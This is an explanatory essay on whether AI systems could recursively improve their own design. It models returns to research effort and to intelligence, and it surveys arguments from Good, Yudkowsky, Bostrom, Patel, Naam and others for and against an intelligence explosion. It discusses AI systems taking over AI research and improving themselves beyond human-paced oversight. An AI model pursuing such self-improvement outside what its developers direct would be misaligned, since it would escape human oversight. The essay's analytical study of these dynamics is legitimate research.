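# Diminishing returns to intelligence, and whether intelligence can efficiently improve its own design

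## What it means for returns to intelligence to diminish

Artificial intelligence (AI) research takes intelligence, so a capable enough AI system could work on its own successor, and that successor could work on the next. Each improvement adds to the systems' ability to design AI, and the next improvement takes a certain amount of design work. Progress speeds up if this ability grows faster than the work required for each improvement, and holds steady if the two grow at the same rate. If the work required grows faster, each step takes longer than the one before, even though every step succeeds.

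Recursive self-improvement is the feedback by which better AI helps to make still better AI. The term covers both strong and weak feedback, which has caused much confusion. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected terms and definitions from more than two dozen publications since 1965. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave two definitions in a single newsletter. In his "maximalist" version, a system designs its successor on its own, and in his "prosaic" version, the AI laboratories' productivity starts to compound. Usage is also inconsistent in the technical literature. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and complained that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" conflate different ambitions. Researchers at METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, have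 stopped using the term for technical purposes and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

An intelligence explosion is the strong case: AI's own work on AI makes progress accelerate, and the acceleration sustains itself. If this happened on a fixed stock of computing hardware, through better programs and training methods alone, it would be a software intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965, thought that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that it might not, because ideas can get harder to find and the feedback can run into bottlenecks. (They use the phrase more strictly, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and call the looser case "self-sustaining acceleration".)

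### Two kinds of return

"Diminishing returns to intelligence" can mean that each additional unit of work adds less intelligence, or that each additional unit of intelligence improves results less. Either can happen without the other.

Returns to research effort are the gains in intelligence that a given amount of work produces. Suppose a team of researchers spends a year halving the computation that an AI model needs, and the next halving takes the same team three years. The returns to their effort have fallen, even though the researchers are no less capable than before.

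Returns to intelligence are how much results improve when the mind, or group of minds, doing the work becomes more capable. A far more capable team may reach the next improvement much sooner if the work is mostly finding a better idea, but it gains very little if the work is mostly waiting for a two-month training run to finish.

Someone who believes that ideas are getting steadily harder to find can still expect an intelligence explosion if they think each new system is much better at finding them. It is also possible to think AI research has plenty of easy improvements left and expect no explosion, because extra intelligence does little to speed up the work. The philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", which Cunningham includes in his collection, is a claim about returns on intelligence: more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent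 systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of self-improving AI, used "returns on cognitive reinvestment" to describe the whole loop, in which mental work goes into making better minds, which then do more mental work. Cunningham and colleagues consider the returns on intelligence poorly understood and rate the link from AI capability to research effort as the hardest part of the loop to measure.

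"Twice as intelligent" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale. Chess programs, for example, are usually rated in Elo points, which reflect how often one player beats another. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the research organisation Epoch AI converted each Elo gain by the chess engine Stockfish into the amount of extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. If every doubling of computing time adds about the same number of points, then an engine that gains points at a steady rate improves linearly when measured in Elo and exponentially when measured in equivalent computing time. The same history can therefore look like slow progress to a sceptic who plots Elo and like a coming explosion to an enthusiast who plots computing time.

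For self-improvement, the natural scale is the amount of research the system can do, because that research feeds back into improving the system. Epoch AI suggests measuring AI software by the human-equivalent hours of research that a given amount of computation yields. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a similar measure for improvements that make a system smarter instead of reducing the computation it needs. It counts such an improvement as a doubling if it adds as much cognitive output as doubling the system's efficiency would.

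### The basic model

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains the mechanism with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two systems. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. Two systems need three months to write 6 papers, and four systems need four and a half months to write 18. The workforce doubles each time, but the work triples, so progress slows. Suppose instead that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, so the second takes 3. Two systems write those in a month and a half, each later doubling takes less time than the last, and in theory the software's efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the process began.

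The same mechanism fits into two short equations. Let A be the level of AI software and C the cumulative research effort, meaning all the work that has gone into the problem so far, with each measured as a multiple of its starting value. Then

A = C^r

The exponent r, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times the software level A doubles for each doubling of total research effort C. At r = 2, doubling total effort quadruples the software level. At r = 0.5, it takes four times the total effort to double the software level.

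The feedback comes in through the labour. AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so the effort they put in each month is proportional to A:

dC/dt = kA

where k is a constant that sets the initial speed. Doubling A means multiplying C by 2^(1/r), so every doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much fresh effort as the doubling before it. Over the same interval the supply of labour has doubled. Divide the growth in the work by the growth in the workforce, and each doubling of A takes

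2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The exponent is negative when r is above 1 and positive when r is below 1, which is why so much of the debate turns on which side of 1 the true value lies.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The table gives what follows for four values of r.

| r | Effort per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Months to reach 32 times the start | Months to reach 1,024 times the start | Months until the series ends |
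|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 34 | 40 | 41 |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 48 | 75 | 110 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 60 | 120 | never |
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 119 | 642 | never |

At r = 2, the first three doublings take 12, about 8.5 and 6 months. Each takes about 0.707 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into about 41 months, which is 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707). At r = 1.2, the total for infinitely many doublings is about 110 months. At r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months, which is ordinary exponential growth. At r = 0.7, the second doubling takes about 16 months and the fifth takes more than three years.

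### What the threshold does and does not imply

Every number in the table's effort column is above 1, so each doubling is harder than the last in all four rows, including the two in which progress explodes. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 78 percent more work than the last, but growth still accelerates because the workforce grows by 100 percent each time. Evidence that AI research is getting harder therefore isn't enough to tell whether progress will accelerate. That depends on how fast the research is getting harder compared with how fast the supply of AI labour is growing.

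The case r = 1 is easy to mistake for research without diminishing returns, because A then rises in proportion to C, so another thousand hours of work always adds the same amount to A. If it were, an explosion would require returns that increase with effort, and most people's experience of research would be strong evidence against that.

But software improvements tend to be proportional. A better training method might cut computation by 10 percent, whatever the starting level. If such improvements never got harder to find, every doubling would take the same effort, A would rise exponentially with C, and r would in effect be infinite. With AI doing the work, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and the whole series would be over in 24 months. At r = 1, by contrast, finding a 10 percent improvement takes twice as much work once the software is twice as good. Linear returns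 are therefore already steeply diminishing, and an explosion requires only returns that diminish a little less steeply.

When r is below 1, the percentage growth rate of A falls over time. In the basic model, A still rises without limit, roughly as time raised to the power r/(1 − r). At r = 0.5 this growth is linear, and at r = 0.7 it is a little faster than the square of the time elapsed.

The value of r also doesn't determine how fast progress is at the start. Forethought supposes that AI takes over all AI research when software is doubling every month, and that r is 0.7. The next doublings then take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. By the end of this "fizzle", the software has improved about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Forethought very roughly equates this with the current yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. For anyone worried about the next year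 or two, the initial speed could matter more than whether r is above or below the threshold.

### Putting the returns on intelligence back in

In the basic model, doubling the software level A doubles the research effort. This is true by definition if A measures research labour directly. On any other scale, doubling A might increase research effort by much less or much more than a factor of two. If research effort is instead proportional to A^s, where s represents the returns to intelligence, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates only if r × s is greater than 1.

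In the basic model, r = 1.5 gives an explosion. But if s is 0.5, so that doubling the software raises research effort by only 41 percent, the product of r and s is 0.75, and each doubling takes 12 percent longer than the last. Conversely, if r is 0.8 and s is 1.5, the product is 1.2 and growth accelerates, even though r is below the usual threshold of 1.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition of the same form from the product of three factors: the return to research, the percentage gain in research effort from a 1 percent gain in capability, and the percentage gain in capability from a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, growth is steady and exponential if it is exactly 1, and growth fades if it is below 1.

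Writing the condition as a product also makes it independent of the scale used to measure software. If software is measured by the square of A instead of A, r doubles, because the square of A doubles twice as often, and s halves, so their product is unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues note that in their own formula, too, the separate factors depend on how capability is measured, but the strength of the full loop does not. An estimate of r alone, on a scale chosen for convenience, can therefore be badly misleading.

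Another simplification concerns people, or programs, working at the same time. The basic model counts only total effort, so a thousand researchers working for a month achieve as much as one researcher working for a thousand months. In practice they duplicate one another's work. Economists handle this with a law of motion that goes back to Charles Jones's work on economic growth in 1995, and Epoch AI applies it to software:

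(dA/dt) ÷ A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here E is the research effort at a given moment and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises, and λ describes how much is gained by adding researchers at one time. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β, and the threshold stays at r = 1 when effort is proportional to A. With λ = 1 the equation reduces to the basic model. When researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1, and for a given r the doublings speed up more gradually above the threshold and slow down more gradually below it. With λ = 0.5 and r still at 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last instead of 0.71, and the series that ended after 41 months now ends after about 75.

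### A stretch of growth before a limit

Forethought gives a few reasons to expect software to follow a power law. People find the easier ideas first, and each idea tends to improve the software by some proportion of its current level, so it is natural to compare doublings of research effort with doublings of the software's level. Many industries show a similar pattern, in which each doubling of cumulative production lowers the unit cost by a steady percentage. For transistors and solar panels, this has lasted for decades. But the evidence from industry is indirect, because production experience isn't research, and Forethought concedes that the power law is one of the assumptions that could overturn its whole analysis if wrong.

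Even if the law holds for a while, r cannot stay constant forever, because no real process reaches infinity. A fixed set of computers can support only so much intelligence, and at that ceiling r is zero because further work improves nothing. The infinite series in the example is best read as describing a stretch of growth before a limit takes hold, but it is still informative about timing. At r = 2 the software reaches 1,024 times its starting level in month 40, only about a month before the mathematical end of the series. Even a ceiling a thousand times above the starting level would therefore barely change the date at which the acceleration stopped, though it would limit how far the process gets.

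Nobody knows where the ceiling is. Forethought sees no good reason why it should lie just above the first systems able to take over AI research, given that humans were merely the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which growth could stall well before any ultimate limit. If training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI is good at improving only one of them, then even a millionfold improvement in that process reduces the total computation by only about half. Some components also have low ceilings. For example, a piece of low-level code that already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

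Direct estimates of r in Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) fall on both sides of 1 with very wide uncertainty, so what people expect depends heavily on how they think design work goes. There are three main views. One is that better minds find improvements at least as fast as the improvements get harder to find, so the loop can run a long way before it meets a limit. Another is that the complexity of minds grows faster than the ability to redesign them, so each gain requires more new understanding than the last one supplied, and progress fades even with machines doing all the work. The third is that experiments, rather than thinking, set the pace of AI research, because they take time and computing power that greater intelligence may be unable to replace. Whitfill and Wu examine this objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence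 Explosion?* (2025).

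## The case that intelligence can keep improving its own design

The idea that better minds will find improvements at least as fast as the improvements get harder to find goes back to I. J. Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected an "explosion" once people had designed a machine good enough to design a better one. The version that everyone quotes comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and it has four steps:

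1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 3 is fairly safe. If people managed to build the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine, being a better designer than people, should be able to build one at least slightly better. (This leaves a small gap, because Good compares the machine with a single human, and a large team would probably have built it.) The same reasoning applies to each later machine, since each is a better designer than whatever built it. But this shows only that each machine improves on the last by some amount. Step 4 holds only if the improvements also stay large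 enough, and Good gives no argument for that in the famous passage.

Suppose each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before. Intelligence reaches 2.6 times its starting level after 10 steps, 117 times after 50 and nearly 14,000 times after 100. Now suppose the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. The total gain is 20.6 percent after five steps and never exceeds about 21.4 percent. Every machine in this series is more intelligent than its designer, but there is no explosion. In an intermediate case, each gain is 10 percent divided by the number of the step (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on). Intelligence then rises without limit, but it takes about 620 steps to double.

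The argument therefore depends on the unstated premise that better designers make proportionately better designs. Chalmers (2010) made this premise explicit in *The Singularity*, calling it the proportionality thesis. He thought denying it might be the most promising way to resist the argument. The paper drew 26 responses, and he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the thesis.

The thesis could fail because designs approach a ceiling, because gains shrink well before any ceiling, or because the kind of intelligence that improves isn't the kind that helps with design. It also doesn't specify how long each improvement takes. If every machine is 10 percent better than its predecessor but takes 10 percent longer to build, intelligence grows by the same absolute amount each year instead of explosively.

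### Returns on reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as an investment problem. Its "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are what an AI gains from working on better algorithms or on more and faster computers.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a nuclear reactor. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows exponentially when it is above 1. In the first self-sustaining human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because some of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 counting only the immediate neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, but the example shows why the delay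 before a return arrives can matter as much as its size.

An AI gets returns sooner by rewriting its own software, or by renting computers that already exist, than by waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1 percent in an hour. Compounded over a year, the hourly return comes to more than 6,000-fold. He therefore expects an AI to work on its code first, and he thinks it could get very far before it needed new hardware.

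Yudkowsky contrasts this expectation with two others. In the first, a "fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish little more than one. In 2013 he knew of nobody who had defended this position seriously and at length, though the philosopher David Thorstad has since made a sustained case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In the second, which Yudkowsky roughly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, k stays barely above 1. The world economy has reinvested its discoveries for decades and grown roughly exponentially, and a world with AIs might do the same at a faster rate.

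The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the matter into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do most of the design work, optimization power grows only as fast as they add staff and money. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system does most of it, so every improvement increases optimization power. Whether growth then speeds up depends on how recalcitrance changes.

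Bostrom's formula fits the basic model. Optimization power is proportional to the software level A, and recalcitrance is proportional to A^(1/r − 1). At r = 1, recalcitrance is constant and growth is exponential. At r = 2, recalcitrance halves each time A quadruples, and at r = 0.5 it doubles each time A doubles. The formula is useful for separating optimization power from recalcitrance, but it contains no evidence about either.

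### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's evidence comes from natural selection, the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. Natural selection has no foresight and simply preserves random mutations and recombinations that happen to help. It worked in essentially the same way throughout the evolution of mammals, yet it led from an ape-like ancestor to humans capable of physics in about five million years. The stretch from *Homo erectus* to modern humans was shorter than the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the later stretch should have taken far longer.

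One objection is that these are just three names on a continuous record, and more progress may have happened in one interval than in the other. Yudkowsky admits to some hand-waving here, but answers that brain size, tools, campfires and the throat shapes needed for speech seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising pace.

He has a better argument, based on brain size. The human brain is around four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation makes the brain more efficient, so that a smaller one could do the same thinking. If extra thinking were worth little, brains should then have shrunk, saving energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, at least for most of that period. And since brains grew only about fourfold, intelligence evidently doesn't always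 require exponentially more hardware for each further step, as some versions of the fizzle assume.

Returns could still have fallen if selection for intelligence became much stronger and hid the fall. Yudkowsky replies that if the benefit of each mutation had collapsed, evolution would have more or less stopped. He relies on a standard result from population genetics, that a mutation with a fitness advantage of s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1 percent advantage has a 2 percent chance of spreading and takes about 1,800 generations. A mutation with a 0.01 percent advantage has a 1 in 5,000 chance and takes about 184,000 generations, which is nearly four million years at 20 years per generation.

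This rules out a collapse in the benefit to *fitness*, which isn't the same as the benefit to thinking. Yudkowsky himself points out that sexual selection can greatly reward being only slightly smarter than a rival, and an AI working on a hard technical problem gets no such reward. The evidence also has a selection effect, because observers exist only on planets where intelligence was not too hard to evolve.

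Natural selection acted on brains from outside, and its strength didn't depend on how intelligent the animals were. Yudkowsky argues that if the evolutionary record shows linear returns, growth should become explosive once a mind improves itself, because each gain increases its ability to make further gains. In the basic model, however, strictly linear returns only reach the threshold of r = 1. He also grants that stronger selection could explain the apparent acceleration in brain size, which leaves linear returns as a reasonable reading, so even a generous interpretation of the fossils doesn't put r clearly above 1. Nobody knows how to convert brain volume or campfires into an ability to do AI research, which is the scale that matters. The record is decent evidence against returns that collapse just below the human level, but it can't show how steeply they fall above it.

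### The reply from culture

A more basic objection is that evolution's improvements to the brain may not explain human success at all. Humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but no human could have got there alone. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees, and they talk and write, so each generation starts with what earlier ones learned. On this view, most of the gap between the species comes from a threshold that human ancestors crossed once, when knowledge began to accumulate. An AI cannot cross that threshold again, so making it individually smarter needn't bring a comparable gain.

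Yudkowsky gives several answers to this objection. Culture depends on individual brains, so chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from one head to another would probably still never understand linear algebra. Humans may also be only slightly past the threshold for accumulating knowledge through culture. People pass on knowledge slowly through speech and text, and a society that could duplicate its best scientists and copy finished skills between them might accumulate knowledge far more effectively. He adds that the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than writing or speech did, which would be odd if the big gain from sharing knowledge had already come.

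The objection still has force, because going from no accumulation to a little might matter more than going from a little to nearly perfect. Yudkowsky concedes this is possible. He is willing to believe that humans have crossed such thresholds, but not that a species this young has crossed all of them.

The culture argument means the Moon landing can't be used to measure the value of better *individual* brains. But it is a weaker objection to the case for self-improving AI, because AI systems can form a culture too. They can work in large numbers, share results, and start with much of what people have written down. If accumulated knowledge is what made humans powerful, a population of AIs that accumulates it faster could still plausibly make rapid progress.

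### What an AI can do to itself that a person cannot

People have reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computing for thousands of years, but they could not enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Those who expect an intelligence explosion think this makes human history a poor guide to how quickly an AI could improve itself. An AI working on its own design would have several advantages that no human researcher has had.

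An AI can read and edit its own code. This is less of an advantage than it seemed in 2013, because most of what a modern AI has learned is stored in billions of numerical settings that nobody can read like an ordinary program. But the program that trains the AI is readable, and researchers regularly improve it without understanding everything it produces.

Every new human scientist needs decades of upbringing and schooling, but a trained AI can be copied with little effort. Its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow, and can add an improvement that one copy finds to all the others.

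Processors also perform billions of steps a second, while neurons perform at most a few hundred, although the two kinds of step are hardly equivalent. Yudkowsky expects better algorithms to matter more than raw speed, and remarks that the dominant species on Earth doesn't have the fastest neurons.

An AI can also run controlled experiments on itself that humans can't run on themselves. It can start two copies from the same saved state, change one thing in one of them, compare the results and delete the worse copy.

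Not all of these advantages change the shape of the curve. In the basic model, a workforce that is ten times as fast makes every doubling ten times quicker but doesn't change r. Copying lets the workforce grow as the software gets more efficient, but the basic model already assumes this. An advantage changes the shape of the curve only if it keeps growing as the AI improves or allows kinds of improvement that human researchers couldn't reach.

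### The comparison with mathematics

Until recently, the case rested on analogies and on reasoning about minds that didn't exist. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) bases his version on what AI systems have done in mathematics. He says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030.

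Patel describes AI models improving very quickly at mathematics. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. By 2025 they could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they began to solve open research problems, and by his account one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each.

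Patel thinks AI research will go the same way as mathematics because similar work produces results in both fields. Much of the recent mathematics came from enormous persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring areas. He thinks many improvements in AI research are of that kind, and his example is the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued to him that people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas that already existed.

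One objection is that mathematics involves more than solving problems. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find deep new fields of inquiry. Patel accepts this but argues that the laborious problem-solving AI does best would be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value one new theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. An AI company mainly wants a training recipe that works, and deep learning has advanced for more than a decade without much new theory.

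This is probably the best part of his argument, because it doesn't require AI to be good at everything. In Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he agrees that current systems are worse than people at almost all jobs, including editing his videos. They need only become excellent at AI research, which would then produce the more general systems. He imagines that this could compress as much progress as separates the language models GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year. In a passage that the economics blog Noahpinion quotes, he estimates that each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human. (Ten times human speed, for 168 hours instead of 40, gives 42.)

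The comparison depends on AI research having answers that a computer can check. AI systems became so good at mathematics and programming contests by practicing on problems with checkable answers. Cindy Wu, a critic, objected that most of the work is finding a measure that captures real progress and that an AI can't game. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text that its developers kept out of training, or how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen. He also argues that real advances tend to carry over to other tasks. For example, researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also worked for general text and images.

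That is a reasonable answer for the early stages of training, where prediction error is what researchers try to reduce. It is weaker for qualities such as good judgement over a month-long project, where a model can score well without having the ability. Checking also takes far more resources than it does in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof without building anything new, but someone has to train a full-scale model to find out whether a training method works at that scale. An AI that had a thousand good ideas in an afternoon might still have the resources to test only a few of them.

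Noahpinion points out that AI went from failing at addition to beating professional mathematicians on some problems in about three years, and that this doesn't count as an intelligence explosion. People were still directing the research and paying for ever larger computers. The leap shows how quickly AI can pass human experts once a field suits its training methods, and it makes an AI takeover of AI research much more believable. It doesn't give a value for r, because it doesn't show how fast further improvements would get harder to find once AI was doing the research.

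People who know the arguments well still disagree about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil put it at about 20 percent and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent.

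## The case that minds are too complex to redesign efficiently

Even if AI becomes as good at research as it has become at mathematics, its self-improvement might still slow down. Each AI might build a better successor, but the work needed to redesign minds might grow faster than the AIs' ability to do it.

Suppose the designer of a mind has to check how each part affects every other part. A mind with 200 parts has 19,900 pairs to check, and one with 400 parts has 79,800. If doubling the number of parts doubles a mind's ability, each new designer is twice as capable as the last but has about four times as much work to do, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. In the basic model, this corresponds to r = 0.5.

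Engineers avoid most of this work by dividing systems into modules that barely affect each other, so the example applies only to minds that nobody can divide this way. The arguments below give other reasons to think that the work grows faster than the designer's ability to do it.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave the best-known version of this argument in 2011, against the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that superhuman AI would bring about a "singularity" by 2045. Their "complexity brake" is the claim that a natural system gets harder to understand the deeper one goes. They say that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation among neurons they find (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). Each discovery therefore adds to what remains to be explained.

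AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) summarizes Allen and Greaves's argument. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake slows attempts to understand the brain. Copying doesn't avoid this problem, because a brain scan is useless without knowledge of how the brain's parts behave. Allen and Greaves thought the brake applied to AI research too, so building from scratch would be no quicker. AI Impacts comments that the argument has too little support to evaluate, because Allen and Greaves didn't measure how fast brain science or AI was progressing.

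In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen didn't seem to have read his book. His main reply to claims about the brain's complexity is that the genome contains relatively little information. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, or roughly 800 million bytes in total. Much of it is repetitive, and Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes his estimate that it compresses to about 50 million bytes. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he gave a figure of 23 million, which was smaller than Microsoft Word.

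A mature brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Kurzweil estimated that describing them would take a million times as much information as the genome contains. The genome instead sets up processes that begin with random wiring and then organise themselves. An engineer could in principle do the same by designing only the processes.

The biologist PZ Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, objected that the genome is only a seed, and that development keeps adding information as cells interact. A simpler problem with the genome argument is that a short design can be very hard to find, just as a 20-character password is short but hard to guess. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at the human brain. The genome limits how long the design can be, but not how much research it takes to find that design, let alone a better one.

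Since then, companies have built highly capable AI without a theory of the brain, so Allen and Greaves were too pessimistic about building from scratch. Lincoln Cannon had objected at the time, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), that such understanding was unnecessary, although he was thinking of scanning and simulating brains.

Kurzweil was right that a fairly short program can produce something very complicated. The code that trains a language model is tiny compared with the model itself. But Myers was also right that the program isn't enough by itself, because training requires information from outside it, in the form of a vast amount of text.

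The complexity brake argument still has some force. Researchers can improve a training method without understanding the model it produces, but when they can't predict the effect of a change, they have to test it, which adds work. Allen and Greaves give a good reason to expect the amount of work to grow, but they don't show that it grows faster than AI's ability to do it.

### Naam's arithmetic

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam quantified this in 2014, starting with chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. Solving the exact equations is impractical for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximations require work that grows with the square of the problem's size.

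Naam asks what would happen if designing minds were similar, so that designing a mind of intelligence level I took I² units of work. In his original post, he concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes the post in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

The 70 percent comes from a square root. An AI at level 2 does 2 units of work, which is enough to build a mind of level √2, or 1.41, about 70 percent of 2. But by the same rule, the human team at level 1 could only have built a mind of level 1, whereas the example begins with the team having built one of level 2. The result is also absurd because, as Gwern points out, the AI could copy itself and get a new AI that is 100 percent as intelligent.

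To fix the calibration, let one unit of work be what the human team did. One unit produced a mind of level 2, so a mind of level I must cost I²/4. The level-2 AI does 2 units of work in the same time, and solving I²/4 = 2 gives a successor at level 2.83. In general,

next level = 2 × √(current level)

The levels run 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approach 4. A mind at level 4 does 4 units of work, exactly enough to build another level-4 mind, so it can only reproduce itself. Naam gives the corrected figures in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the post. The first AI's successor is 40 percent more intelligent, the next gain is 19 percent, and intelligence never more than doubles in total.

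Even the corrected ceiling depends on two odd assumptions. One is that every generation has the same fixed amount of time to design its successor. Doubling that time would raise the ceiling from 4 to 8. The other is that each generation starts from scratch. In reality, an AI at level 2 already has its own complete level-2 design to work from.

Suppose instead that work accumulates, and I²/4 is the total needed to reach level I, including everything earlier generations did. Call this total C. An AI at level I adds I units of work per period, so

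C = I²/4 and dC/dt = I, which gives dI/dt = 2

The AI gains two levels every period, indefinitely.

| Periods since the first AI | Level if each generation starts afresh | Level if work accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 8 |
| 10 | just under 4 | 22 |

This is the r = 0.5 case of the basic model. Going from level 2 to level 4 takes one period, from 4 to 8 takes two, and from 8 to 16 takes four. Naam's main conclusion still holds because there is no explosion, but there is no longer a ceiling on intelligence.

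The same holds for other exponents. If total cost grows as I to the power p, then r is 1/p, and growth accelerates only if p is below 1. At p = 1, growth is exponential. So Naam is roughly right that nothing takes off unless the difficulty is linear or very close to it. But even if each generation starts afresh, small changes in p greatly change the ceiling, which is 4 times the human team's level at p = 2, 8 times at p = 1.5, and 2,048 times at p = 1.1.

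So the argument depends on the exponent, and Naam's only support for an exponent of two is the analogy with chemistry. In a follow-up post he defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research, which is a sensible scale. But the number of electrons in a molecule has no obvious connection with that ability, so chemistry can't show how fast the work rises as it increases.

Gwern also argues that problems that are very hard to solve exactly are often easy to solve well enough. An AI looking for a better successor doesn't need the best possible one. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of a very hard problem, and Naam uses it too. Yet by 2007, programs had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible.

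Naam's second argument regards a large corporation as an entity with far more than human intelligence. One such corporation, the chipmaker Intel, uses tens of thousands of people and a huge number of processors to design better processors. That feedback helped sustain decades of exponential progress, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant.

Intel is a good example of feedback without an explosion, but its feedback was weak. Better processors gave the engineers better tools, but people still did most of the thinking, and their number grew only as fast as Intel hired them. In the basic model, doubling the quality of the product doubles the workforce. Intel would be a much closer comparison to self-improving AI if each new generation of chips had also doubled the number of engineers.

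Naam makes a stronger point when he says that an AI smarter than any one person wouldn't be smarter than everyone who contributed to it combined, which may be hundreds of thousands of people if we count those who worked on the hardware. Self-improvement could therefore start slowly, with the first such AI adding only a little to the human effort. However, an AI company can run many copies, so the comparison soon becomes one between many AIs and a whole industry.

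Gwern's other main reply is that a ceiling matters less than Naam suggests. Neither Good's argument nor that of the novelist Vernor Vinge, whom Naam criticises, requires intelligence to grow forever. Even in Naam's corrected model, the AI ends up nearly four times as capable as the entire team that built it.

### Minds and their surroundings

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, published in November 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He says that improving the brain alone soon stops helping, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt doesn't increase output if everything else runs at the old speed.

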